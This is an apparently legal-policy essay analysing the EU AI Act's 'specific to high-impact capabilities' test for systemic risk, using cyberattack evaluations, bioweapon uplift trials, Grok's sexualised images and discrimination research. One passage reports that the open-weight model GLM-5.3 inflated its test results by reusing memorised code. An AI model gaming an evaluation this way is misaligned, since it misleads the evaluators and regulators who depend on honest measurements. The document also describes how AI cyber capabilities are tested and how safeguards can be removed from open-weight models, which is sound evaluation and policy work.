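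The provider first compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic. It has to draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1, which include risks to non-discrimination. It must also take into account general research, information about similar models, serious incidents and near misses, and anything relevant the AI Office or the scientific panel has communicated. The Code's suggested methods for gathering general information include consultations about the effects on vulnerable groups and market analyses of what other models can do. A careful provider would therefore know a good deal about whether weaker models also discriminate. Discrimination clearly belongs on the list at this stage.

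Next, the provider analyses the nature and sources of each risk. Market impact and propagation are easy to show, because a biased model used in many hiring products would repeat its bias in all of them. The risk also grows with the model's reach, and it is hard to reverse if rejected applicants never learn why.

Specificity is harder to show because the obvious source of discrimination is bias, which the Code lists as a propensity rather than a capability. However, Appendix 1.3.1 also lists "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", which it describes by their effect without naming any skill. One capability that might qualify is the ability to read a long application and write an assessment so convincing that employers leave the decision to the model. If employers trust only the best models with such decisions, an advanced capability helps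 to cause the discrimination, even though weaker models have the same bias.

Finally, the provider decides which of the listed risks are systemic. It would drop discrimination under the exclusive reading, because weaker models also discriminate, whereas it would keep discrimination under the presence reading. Under the risk-increase and causal readings, it would need evidence about whether more capable models discriminate more or make more of the decisions. The Code does not choose between the readings, so two providers with nearly identical models could reach opposite conclusions in good faith.

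A provider should not automatically drop a risk because evidence is missing. A recital of the Code invokes the precautionary principle for systemic risks when scientific data do not yet allow a full assessment. It adds that providers should extrapolate current rates of adoption and development when identifying risks.

If the provider identifies discrimination as a systemic risk, it must develop scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and set criteria for an acceptable level of risk. It may not proceed with the model while the risk is unacceptable. For the four specified risks, the criteria must include tiers defined by the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached, but the provider may use other criteria for discrimination if tiers do not suit that risk.

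If the provider leaves discrimination out, none of this applies to it, including the evaluation by independent outsiders, which covers only the risks the provider has identified. Two safeguards remain. The provider must keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment so that it can show them to the AI Office on request. It must also report serious incidents. When it learns that its model has led to an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, it has 15 days to send a first report, so it could have to report discrimination that it had decided not to assess.

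### From five compulsory risks to four

The second draft of the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 19 December 2024, made it compulsory to assess five "selected" risks. One of them, "large-scale, illegal discrimination", is no longer compulsory. The draft gave the example of automated decision systems that discriminate against large numbers of people. It excluded intentional misuse of the model and the lawful exercise of free expression from this risk.

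According to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the third draft followed on 11 March 2025. It moved discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to an optional one, which also included privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and other matters. The final text of July 2025 dropped the optional list but did not return discrimination to the compulsory one.

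| | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory risks | Cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of human oversight, discrimination | The same without discrimination (loss of oversight became loss of control) | The same four as in the third draft |
| Discrimination | Compulsory | Optional | An example to draw on under Measure 2.1 |
| Other fundamental-rights risks | "Additional" risks to consider | Optional | Examples to draw on under Measure 2.1 |
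| Risk tiers | For every identified risk | Compulsory only for the selected risks | For every identified risk, with other criteria allowed in some cases outside the four |

The second draft gives only weak support for a broad reading of "specific to". In the text the European Commission circulated, the drafters traced discrimination to "model propensities", which they defined as characteristics "beyond capabilities". They also named specificity to high-impact capabilities as the first consideration in choosing which risks to list, but they did not explain how a risk that comes from something other than capabilities could be specific to them.

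Their other considerations may explain the choice better. They asked whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether a provider could assess it and whether anyone had already assessed it. Discrimination does well on all three, and none of them comes from Article 3(65).

In a note added to the same draft, the AI Office pointed out that systemic risk must have a uniform meaning for all providers, including those that do not sign the Code, and that the lists of risks might belong in its own guidelines instead. The lists stayed in the Code, but the note shows that the AI Office did not regard the experts' selection as settling the definition.

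The final text gives fundamental rights more weight than the word "optional" suggested. Signatories must now consider them, and the text includes an entry, absent from the second draft, on capabilities that could seriously infringe fundamental rights. The description of harmful manipulation also mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or disability. However, the final text no longer guarantees that discrimination will be assessed, as the second draft did.

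### The drafters' reasons and the objections

The drafters justified the March 2025 change by saying that these risks are "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", as quoted in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a response by the digital-rights organisation Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT). The drafters named the Act's rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

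Pointing out that other laws cover discrimination does not explain what "specific to" means. Article 3(65) contains no exception for risks that other laws cover, and criminal law already covers cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Those other laws may be a reason to focus a voluntary code on the gaps, but they do not show that discrimination falls outside the definition.

CDT also disputes that the other laws fill the gap:

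- Most of the AI Act's other duties apply to systems. A product built on a risky model may fall outside them, and the maker of a high-risk product has to deal only with risks that it can reasonably reduce through its own design or information.
- Under the GDPR, whether a model contains personal data at all depends on a case-by-case assessment.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
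- The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeeper" companies and has no assessment of fundamental-rights risks.

CDT inferred from the third draft that a further reason was a narrow interpretation, which required a cause-and-effect relationship between high-impact capabilities and the risk. This inference was sound, because under the draft providers were to select a risk from the optional list only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities. The chairs later confirmed how much weight they gave to that condition.

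CDT mainly objects that this interpretation adds a second test. A model has to cross the threshold for systemic risk, and then each risk has to relate to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the second test comes from Article 3(65), so the objection is to the Act itself. CDT also points out that providers must report serious incidents that infringe fundamental rights. This duty shows that the legislature wanted providers to watch for such harm, but it does not show that each kind of harm is a systemic risk.

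In its strongest argument, CDT accepts the narrow interpretation but disputes the result. It cites research which found that larger language models can understand African-American English better and yet be more prejudiced against its speakers. If so, at least one form of discrimination grows as models become more capable, and it could qualify under the risk-increase reading. One study of one dialect does not establish this for discrimination in general, and size is not quite the same as capability. But a provider that applied Measure 2.1 properly would have to look for this kind of evidence.

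Some of the Act's negotiators objected too. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) reports that the lead negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, arguing that systemic risks need not relate only to high-impact capabilities and can result simply from large-scale adoption. Caroli worked on the Act for the European Parliament, so the article is partly a participant's view. Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT, so the two criticisms are not independent.

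The letter is evidence of what some negotiators intended, but Parliament and the Council adopted a text that makes specificity a condition. The Court of Justice is unlikely to disregard that condition because of a letter written a year later.

Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues say that the negotiators deliberately took recital 110, which gives examples of systemic risk, almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international set of commitments for developers of advanced AI. The examples were therefore not written to illustrate the words "specific to". This makes the recital a somewhat weaker guide to those words than it first appears, although the legislature chose to include the examples in the same law.

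The criticism was fairly wide. CAIDP, a policy group that took part in three of the four working groups, objected that the draft moved away from the Act's protection of fundamental rights. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, criticised the choice of selected risks in its comments, *EU AI Act*, and noted that it had done so since the first draft. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues blame pressure from industry for the change. Their evidence is a remark by an unnamed workshop participant, who spoke of reducing requirements so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The remark shows that this argument was circulating, but not that it caused the change.

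### Why the drafters expected so few providers

In a statement accompanying the final Code, the chairs and vice-chairs of the chapter said they had assumed that "only about 5-15 providers" would have the duties on systemic risk, because the risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They called this requirement the "core component" of the definition.

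The second draft of the Code already assumed that few providers would have models with systemic risk, and it warned that the Code might need significant changes if their number grew considerably. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that information from the AI Office seemed to confirm this assumption. The Commission later described the Code's Safety and Security chapter as relevant only to a "small number of providers of the most advanced models".

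The chairs conflate two questions. Classification under Article 51 determines how many providers are covered, whereas the specificity requirement mostly affects which risks each provider must assess. A narrow reading of that requirement would reduce the number of providers only if some used it under Article 52 to escape classification. The comparison with the most advanced models does support keeping the group of providers small, but that comparison comes from the definition of high-impact capabilities in Article 3(64).

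The chairs worried that the compute presumption would soon capture hundreds of models. They asked the Commission to address this by raising the threshold, giving providers a rapid and reliable way to contest the presumption, or exploring thresholds based on capabilities. They said it could also publish enforcement priorities stating that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

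The chairs evidently made that last request because they thought the Commission had not yet stated this clearly enough and might enforce the Act more broadly. Their phrase would not have settled the matter either, since it fits both the exclusive and the risk-increase readings.

### The Commission's list of July 2026

The Commission described systemic risk in a press release about the start of its enforcement powers, IP/26/1714, which Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates to 30 July 2026. As Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports it, providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm. The examples include "threats to fundamental rights" in addition to the Code's four specified risks.

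One explanation is that the Commission was summarising both parts of Measure 2.1, which requires signatories to identify the four specified risks and to consider fundamental rights when they look for others. If so, the announcement is imprecise but changes nothing, and a provider must *consider* threats to fundamental rights but *address* them only if they turn out to be systemic.

The other explanation is that the Commission regards serious threats to fundamental rights as systemic risks in their own right. That view would go beyond the Code and would be hard to reconcile with the exclusive reading, because weaker models threaten privacy and equal treatment too. The announcement is not enough to support that conclusion, because it is a press release for a general audience and lists examples without explaining what makes a risk specific to high-impact capabilities.

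Even so, it means that a provider that leaves all fundamental-rights risks out of its assessment could no longer claim that the Commission never hinted at a different view. That may matter if the Commission later has to decide whether a breach was negligent.

Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, said that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale". Her words suggest a difference of degree, which fits the risk-increase reading best, but she was explaining a policy, not interpreting Article 3(65).

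### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models in August 2026, on 24 August according to Mätzler or 29 August according to Mondaq (2026). The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler was close to the events, as his firm represents providers of these models, and because 29 August was a Saturday.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One set covered safety and security, independent external evaluations, and monitoring models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set, about training data summaries and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published such summaries nor joined the AI Office's informal dialogues. Mätzler adds that providers of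 models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

The topics that Mondaq lists cover how providers test, protect and monitor their models, but not which risks they choose to assess. Providers' answers may still reveal that choice, because under the Code external evaluators test a model for particular systemic risks. A provider that describes those evaluations will usually show which risks it identified and therefore which it left out.

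Requests for information are a preliminary tool and contain no interpretation of the Act. Mondaq's account of enforcement so far mentions no decision or judgment on the meaning of "specific to". A court case about a fine would take time, because the Commission only recently gained the power to impose one.

An official interpretation could come sooner from a Commission decision on a provider's arguments under Article 52, or from a complaint. Article 89(2) lets companies that build products on a model complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has breached the Act, including the duties on systemic risk. If a maker of hiring software complained that a provider had never assessed its model for discrimination, the AI Office would have to decide whether Article 55 required that assessment.

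## Does a risk that weaker models also pose qualify?

To decide such a complaint, the AI Office would need evidence as well as an interpretation of the law. On the presence reading, it would only have to find that the most advanced models have the capability behind the discrimination. On every other reading, it would need to know something about what weaker models do, or what the same model would do if it were less capable. Much more is known about this for some kinds of risk than for others.

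### Cyberattacks

Signatories of the Code must treat large-scale cyberattacks as a systemic risk in any case, but a provider that has not signed could argue that weaker models pose the same danger. Cyberattacks are also the area with the best measurements. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours.

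AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results from April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, completed 16 steps on average and never reached the end. The newer Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and took over the network in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

Ten attempts are too few to rule out luck. If both models had the same chance of success, Mythos Preview would still achieve all three takeovers about one time in ten. In May, however, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, so luck is no longer a good explanation.

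The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is larger in takeovers than in steps completed. In April, Mythos Preview completed about 1.4 times as many steps as Opus 4.6, and it took over the network three times, while Opus 4.6 never did. Takeovers matter more for the severity of harm, because an intruder who gets stuck halfway does not control the network.

The test also comes close to the thought experiment behind the causal reading, in which capability is reduced and everything else stays the same. AISI gave both models the same network and the same limit on how much text they could process, so the difference almost certainly comes from the models' capabilities. There is therefore a good case that the risk qualifies on both the risk-increase and causal readings.

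The answer is less stable under the exclusive reading. "Helping with a cyberattack" would not qualify, because older models could already complete parts of the attack. "Taking over a company network without human help" would have qualified in April, when only one model had done it, but not by August, when a weaker model had done it too.

A gap between two models' test scores does not by itself show a gap in risk. AISI's network had no active defenders and models were not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Good defences might stop both models, in which case R(F) and R(W) would be close together for a large bank but far apart for a small firm with neglected software.

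### Biological weapons

Biological risk is much harder to measure, because getting a useful answer from a model is only a small part of the work. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the core laboratory task, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

This result is easy to misuse in an argument about Article 3(65). Its baseline was the internet rather than a weaker model, so it does not measure the increase in risk over weaker models, which is what matters under the risk-increase reading. A provider could truthfully report that language models gave these novices no measurable advantage, but that would not show that its own model adds nothing to the risk from weaker ones.

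The trial might still set an indirect limit on an advanced model's advantage over a weaker one. If the weaker model helps novices at least as much as the internet alone does, that advantage cannot be larger than the advanced model's advantage over the internet, and Hong and colleagues found no advantage over the internet. But the limit is very loose because few participants succeeded, about four in one group and five in the other, judging by the percentages. With those numbers, a standard calculation gives a range for the success rate with language models from one fifth of the rate with the internet alone to nearly three times that rate.

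The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are weaker by the standards of late 2026, so its result is now better evidence about R(W) than about R(F).

To answer the legal question, a trial would need to compare three groups: one using a leading model, one using a weaker model and one using only the internet. It would have to be large. If 6% of people succeeded with the weaker model and 12% with the leading one, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nobody is likely to do this for every new model, so providers will rely on cheaper tests, such as written questions about laboratory methods, even though it is uncertain how the results relate to real attacks.

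Specialised models complicate the comparison further. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a model that generates proteins, meets many of the Act's criteria for systemic risk, although the Act is ambiguous about biological models. It treats recital 110, which mentions lower barriers to weapons development, as a sign that lawmakers had more in mind than models that work with human language. A general chatbot may add little if an attacker can get the decisive help from a specialised tool, but it may add a lot if the attacker needs the chatbot to understand and operate that tool.

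The biological case is therefore still unsettled on the risk-increase and causal readings. The Code makes this risk compulsory anyway, and a precautionary approach can justify that when a mistake could kill many people. But the risk's inclusion in the Code does not prove that the gap exists.

### Sexualised images

In January 2026, Grok, a chatbot that xAI has built into the social network X, produced sexualised images of real people on a large scale and without their consent. According to Hacker and colleagues, the controversy also involved sexual images of children. They consider it a nearly perfect example of the harm that can follow when a company combines a model with a large platform.

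Hacker and colleagues also cite several studies of image models that were not among the most advanced but were used for "nudification", which turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. That is enough to exclude the risk on the exclusive reading. It does not settle whether the risk qualifies on the risk-increase reading, because they do not compare the number or realism of those images with what Grok produced.

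For sexualised images, however, we have good reason to expect a small gap. Once a fake is convincing enough to humiliate someone, a more realistic version does little additional harm, so weaker models may already be capable enough to cause most of the harm. In a network attack, by contrast, each further step gives the attacker more control.

Grok stood out mostly because of the product around the model. Users could make an image and publish it to a large audience in the same place, and the safeguards failed to stop them. If X had offered the same users an older image generator with equally poor safeguards, much of the harm would probably have remained, so the causal reading does not clearly include this risk either. A more capable model might follow instructions better or keep a face more recognisable, and evidence that this led to more victims would change the answer.

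Which model produced the images also matters. A chatbot can pass a request to a separate image generator, in which case the language model's strength in mathematics or programming is irrelevant. A provider or regulator would have to ask whether the image generator is itself a general-purpose model, and whether its ability to edit photographs matches that of the most advanced general-purpose models.

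On the evidence so far, only the presence reading clearly includes this case. Even that reading would apply only to providers that have a model with Article 55 duties, so it would not cover a small company that offers only a nudification app.

### Discrimination

Research on discrimination has produced less consistent results, partly because "bias" can mean several things. Hacker and colleagues note that larger models can show less of certain explicit biases, according to Anthropic's research on Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model with feedback based on written principles. They also cite work suggesting that implicit bias increases with model size in the Llama and OpenAI GPT families. Jeong and colleagues (2024) compared models and found that bias depends heavily on the model and the context, and that larger models are not reliably fairer.

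The most recent of these studies, by Bai and colleagues (2025) in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, helps explain the disagreement. They found that models that appear unbiased when asked directly still form biased associations. Developers can train a model to reject an openly racist statement without removing the associations that affect which of two similar job applications it prefers. Explicit bias could therefore fall while implicit bias stayed level or rose.

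The answer therefore depends on how the risk is described. A risk described as "producing racist statements" probably does not increase with capability, but one described as "ranking applicants unfairly in ways that are hard to notice" might. The evidence is not strong enough to establish the second claim. Most of it concerns model size, which is only a rough guide to capability, and the findings for two families of models may not hold for others.

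Hacker and colleagues call the findings mixed but conclude that large-scale discrimination is specific to the most advanced models. They reason that these models are more widely deployed, that users trust them more, and that subtle bias persists in them. The persistence of bias does not support their conclusion, because on their own reading the risk must be significantly higher than with weaker models. Wider deployment is a matter of reach, which is not a capability. Greater user trust is a stronger reason, but they do not measure it.

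An invented example shows why trust could matter. A company makes 1,000 hiring decisions a year and lets a weaker model make 100 of them. The model's bias wrongly excludes 4 people. The company then buys an advanced model with half the bias rate and trusts it with 900 decisions. This model wrongly excludes 18 people, 4.5 times as many, even though the bias per decision is lower and the number of companies using the model has not changed. If the company trusts the better model because of its abilities, the increase satisfies both the risk-increase and causal readings.

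Several researchers counted discrimination as a systemic risk before the Code was final. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts, made harmful bias and discrimination one of four categories it derived from the Act. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) used the examples in recital 110 to choose its literature search terms. Both papers quote the words "specific to", but neither based its categories or search terms on a comparison of advanced and weaker models. They show that informed readers expected the Act to cover discrimination, but not that the risk grows with capability.

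A careful provider should therefore assess the forms of discrimination where there is some evidence of an increase over weaker models, especially in decisions that people let the model make. On the risk-increase reading, the provider could reasonably leave out forms that weaker models produce just as often.

### Which weaker model is the baseline?

Neither the Act nor the Code specifies which weaker model a provider should use for R(W). In AISI's April test, the natural comparison was with Claude Opus 4.6, a model only two months older. Opus 4.6 was a leading model when Anthropic released it, so one could object that it does not count as a weaker model.

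Later tests offer other possible baselines. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and also gave results for GLM-5.2, from another Chinese company, Z.ai. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The table combines figures from AISI and CAISI (2026) for the same 32-step attack.

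| Model | Access | Average steps completed | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 11 | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 16 | None in April 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable US models in the joint report | Closed | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 |

If a regulator required the risk to be at least twice the baseline, the strongest US models would meet that threshold against GLM-5.2 when risk is measured by steps, with a ratio of 2.6. They would not meet it against Kimi K3, where the ratio is 1.7. But the best of them would meet it against Kimi K3 if risk were measured by takeovers, with seven successes against one. A provider that could choose both the baseline and the measure could therefore often determine whether its model met the threshold.

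Even the sevenfold difference could shrink in practice, because an attacker can try more than once. If Kimi K3 succeeds in 1 of 10 attempts, twelve attempts give a 72% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt with a model that succeeds 7 times in 10. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody notices the failures, which is more plausible for a neglected network than for a guarded one.

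The best baseline would be the model that an attacker or ordinary user would most likely use if the advanced model did not exist. For a cyberattack, that would usually be the strongest of the weaker models that the attacker could obtain and afford. For hiring, it might be the model that software companies used the year before. This approach also fits the causal reading, because it is meant to isolate what the extra capability changes. The baseline would differ between risks, but providers could explain and document their choice.

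### With or without safeguards

CAISI tested the closed US models with their safeguards disabled to measure their maximum capabilities. The public versions have safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks in the tests.

If a provider compared the models as the public can use them, a leading model's refusals could bring its cyber risk below that of Kimi K3, and the risk-increase reading would exclude that risk. The provider would no longer have to assess or mitigate it, even though the provider's safeguards kept it low. If the provider then removed the safeguards, the risk would qualify again. It is hard to accept an interpretation that frees a provider from a duty because the provider has fulfilled it.

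It is better to ignore safeguards when identifying the risk, both for the model being assessed and for weaker models, and to consider them when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 3(65) links the risk to capabilities, even though Article 3(2) defines risk by probability and safeguards lower the probability of harm. Safeguards usually make a capability harder to use without removing it, and they can fail.

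A comparison without safeguards is also realistic for open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer loses control over monitoring and user bans after publishing the weights. Someone with the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

### Do freely downloadable models count?

Article 3 doesn't exclude open-weight models from the comparison. Among weaker models, these need the most attention because a developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. If open-weight models are nearly as capable as the leading closed models, the closed models may add little risk.

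Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed models by four months on average since January. Its researchers compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, they took the strongest open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test was lenient, because an open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in just 5% of statistical resamples. The lag was six months under a stricter test that required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score.

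Epoch AI thinks its figure may still be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve public scores. Leading developers of closed models also don't always release their strongest models.

The lag may differ for each capability. In July 2026, AISI put it at four to seven months for cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI thought its methods slightly underestimated what open-weight models can do, and it warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from this result, so the lag for biology can't be assumed to be the same. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a newer estimate, from October, of six to seven months for cyberattacks, when the strongest open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

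Individual tests can make the gap look much smaller. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on Google Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. But Mythos Preview came out in April and GLM-5.3 in August, so their similar results are consistent with GLM-5.3 being several months behind the newest closed models.

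The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In separate tests with flaws planted in open-source code, GLM-5.3 used code reconstructed from memory in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. This can make a model look better at finding unknown flaws than it is. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it is unclear whether it makes the gap between open-weight and closed models look smaller or larger than it is.

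GLM-5.3 can serve as the weaker baseline only if it is worse than the leading models at building attacks. If it is, the provider of a closed model must still ask whether its model increases the risk significantly beyond that baseline. The availability of a free alternative therefore does not settle whether the risk qualifies.

The date of the comparison also matters because, with a lag of about half a year, weaker models may soon have an ability that only the leading models had when a provider did its assessment.

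Some people argue that open-weight models also reduce risk. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers can adapt within a week but a hospital cannot. Article 3(2) does not let a provider subtract a model's general benefits from its risks. Help for defenders counts only to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, and that effect is very hard to measure.

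### The Code's own comparison between models

The Code has a rule for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than another model, but it may not solve the baseline problem. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the rule's main use is to exempt a signatory from having to let independent outsiders evaluate its model. The signatory must show that the model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply with the Code, partly through comparable performance on benchmarks. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the same status can excuse a signatory from publishing summaries of its safety framework and model report.

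The rule confirms that the drafters considered it practical to compare two models and attach legal consequences to the result. A provider could use the same method to estimate R(F) and R(W), testing both models on the same tasks and recording any differences that the tests might miss.

Under the Code, a new model counts as similarly safe if it is no more dangerous than a model that has complied with the Code, which may itself be one of the most advanced. That is the wrong baseline for the specificity requirement, which compares the most advanced models with weaker ones. Suppose a company releases a smaller version of its flagship model, with the same safeguards and slightly lower scores in cyberattack tests. The smaller version could be similarly safe and still pose a far greater cyber risk than any substantially weaker model.

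A risk that fails the specificity requirement falls outside Article 55, whereas a similarly safe model still has systemic risks and its provider is only excused from certain procedures. A provider also could not establish similar safety just by pointing to an open-weight model with equally dangerous abilities, because the comparison model must already have been shown to comply.

### Separating the concept from the duties

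Hacker and colleagues propose amending the Act so that its definition of systemic risk no longer refers to the most advanced models. This would remove the need to find a baseline. A separate threshold would determine which providers have duties.

They take their idea of systemic risk partly from finance. The EU's law on the European Systemic Risk Board defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have serious consequences for the internal market and the real economy. A bank does not need to be especially advanced to cause such a disruption. Similarly, the Digital Services Act selects platforms by their number of users, not by how advanced they are.

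Hacker and colleagues propose four features of systemic risk from AI: the scale of the harm, whether it damages groups or institutions beyond the sum of individual injuries, whether it is irreversible, and whether connections between systems can make it spread unpredictably. The source could be a single widely used model, several models that fail in the same way, a model combined with a platform, or a model used inside an institution such as a police force. They would also delete the separate requirement of a significant impact on the Union market, because harm to dignity or democracy may not show up clearly in markets.

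The proposal would greatly change how the Act treats sexualised images and discrimination. A provider above the threshold would have to assess these risks as soon as the harm was serious and widespread enough, and could no longer object that older models pose them too. Little would change for cyberattacks, because there is already a good case that they qualify.

The proposal would not, by itself, impose duties on the providers of those older models. Hacker and colleagues cite recurring failures caused by old AI systems in banks as evidence that less advanced technology can be dangerous. Under their scheme, those failures could count as a systemic risk, but Article 55 would still not cover the systems if their providers fell below the threshold. The scheme would, however, give the leading providers more work.

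A law that used compute alone to decide who has duties could treat two models with similar abilities very differently. Epoch AI estimates that training the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, below the Act's threshold of 10^25, and that training GPT-5 took more than ten times as many. Yet their scores on Epoch's index were close, at 148 and 150. Hacker and colleagues allow for benchmark results as an alternative to compute, which would help in such a case.

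The baseline would still have some use. A provider that had to assess sexualised images would still want to know how much harm its safeguards could prevent if people could switch to another image generator. But it would ask this when choosing what to do about the risk, after accepting that the risk exists. This order is better because the provider would have less reason to look for a convenient weaker model, and a lack of data would no longer exclude sexualised images from its assessment.

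### The case for a narrow definition

The best argument for keeping the specificity requirement is legal certainty. Without the requirement, the definition would cover significant negative effects on "society as a whole", and people disagree widely about what those effects are. Before releasing a model, a provider that risks a fine needs to know which harms it must examine. The specificity requirement accounts for most of the harms the definition excludes, because a leading model usually meets the other conditions.

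The requirement gives this certainty only if providers can predict how the Commission will apply it, and the four cases suggest that they often cannot. Whether cyberattacks qualify depends on the baseline, and whether discrimination qualifies depends on how the risk is described. A fixed list, such as the Code's four compulsory risks, is more predictable than a broad or narrow definition, but it will miss new dangers unless someone updates it.

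The second argument is proportionality. Every extra risk requires more tests and expert time, and a provider that examines twenty harms superficially might overlook the most dangerous one. This is a real concern in biology, where even a good study has trouble detecting an effect. Yet the chapter of the Code published by the European Commission already lets providers adjust the depth and documentation of an assessment to the size of the risk, and it favours simpler ways for smaller companies to comply. Providers could therefore assess a common, well-understood harm briefly, and a broad definition need not require the full procedure for every possible harm.

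The third argument is that other rules already cover many of the excluded risks. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) distinguishes the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, which deal with particular uses such as employment, education and essential services, from its rules on systemic risk, which deal with capabilities that could cause widespread harm before anyone has chosen a particular use. This division makes sense for hiring, because a company that sells recruitment software knows the job and the data better than the provider of the underlying model does, and can test how the complete product treats different applicants.

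Much of the legal protection against sexualised images comes from the Digital Services Act. Hacker and colleagues explain that very large platforms must assess the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights and risks related to gender-based violence. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, when such a platform integrates a model into its services, its risk management is presumed to fulfil the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

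Hacker and colleagues think this presumption can work only if platforms examine the model and the platform together. A platform would have to examine how its recommendation system spreads the model's output, and the provider would have to consider the platforms on which its model will run. The Grok case supports their point, because testing the image generator alone or reviewing X without it would have missed part of the danger. The Digital Services Act also does not address a person who runs an image model at home and sends the result privately to a victim's employer. The AI Act's new ban on AI systems that generate such images may help, but only against those who market or use the systems.

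These other laws give the most protection against risks with the least evidence of specificity, such as sexualised images and biased hiring. Both have dedicated rules, and advanced capabilities may add little to either risk. Someone planning a cyberattack or a biological attack does not need a large platform or a product for a listed high-risk use, so duties on the model's provider matter more for those risks. The risk-increase reading is therefore easier to defend as policy than it would be if Article 55 were the only protection.

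Some harms are still not covered by any of these rules. A woman might ask a general chatbot what salary to request and receive a lower figure than a man with the same experience. The high-risk rules might not apply because the chatbot is not recruitment software, and the Digital Services Act might not apply because it may not be part of a very large platform. If older chatbots gave equally biased advice, the provider would not have to assess this bias under the risk-increase reading either.

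## Does a risk that comes from wide use qualify?

Biased salary advice from an AI model does little harm to society if a few hundred people get it, but the same advice could widen the pay gap between women and men if tens of millions do. Whether Article 55 covers this kind of harm depends on the role of reach in Article 3(65)'s definition of systemic risk.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers harms that come from wide use. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, usually through a product, excluding those who only read something the model wrote. Its examples include a chatbot that always argues against AI regulation, one that repeats gender stereotypes in stories, and one that misinforms people about climate change. Each conversation has little effect, but the effects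 add up. According to the study, these harms are less severe than those of dangerous capabilities but almost certain to be happening already, and any reasonably capable model can cause them.

### Where a risk comes from and how large it is

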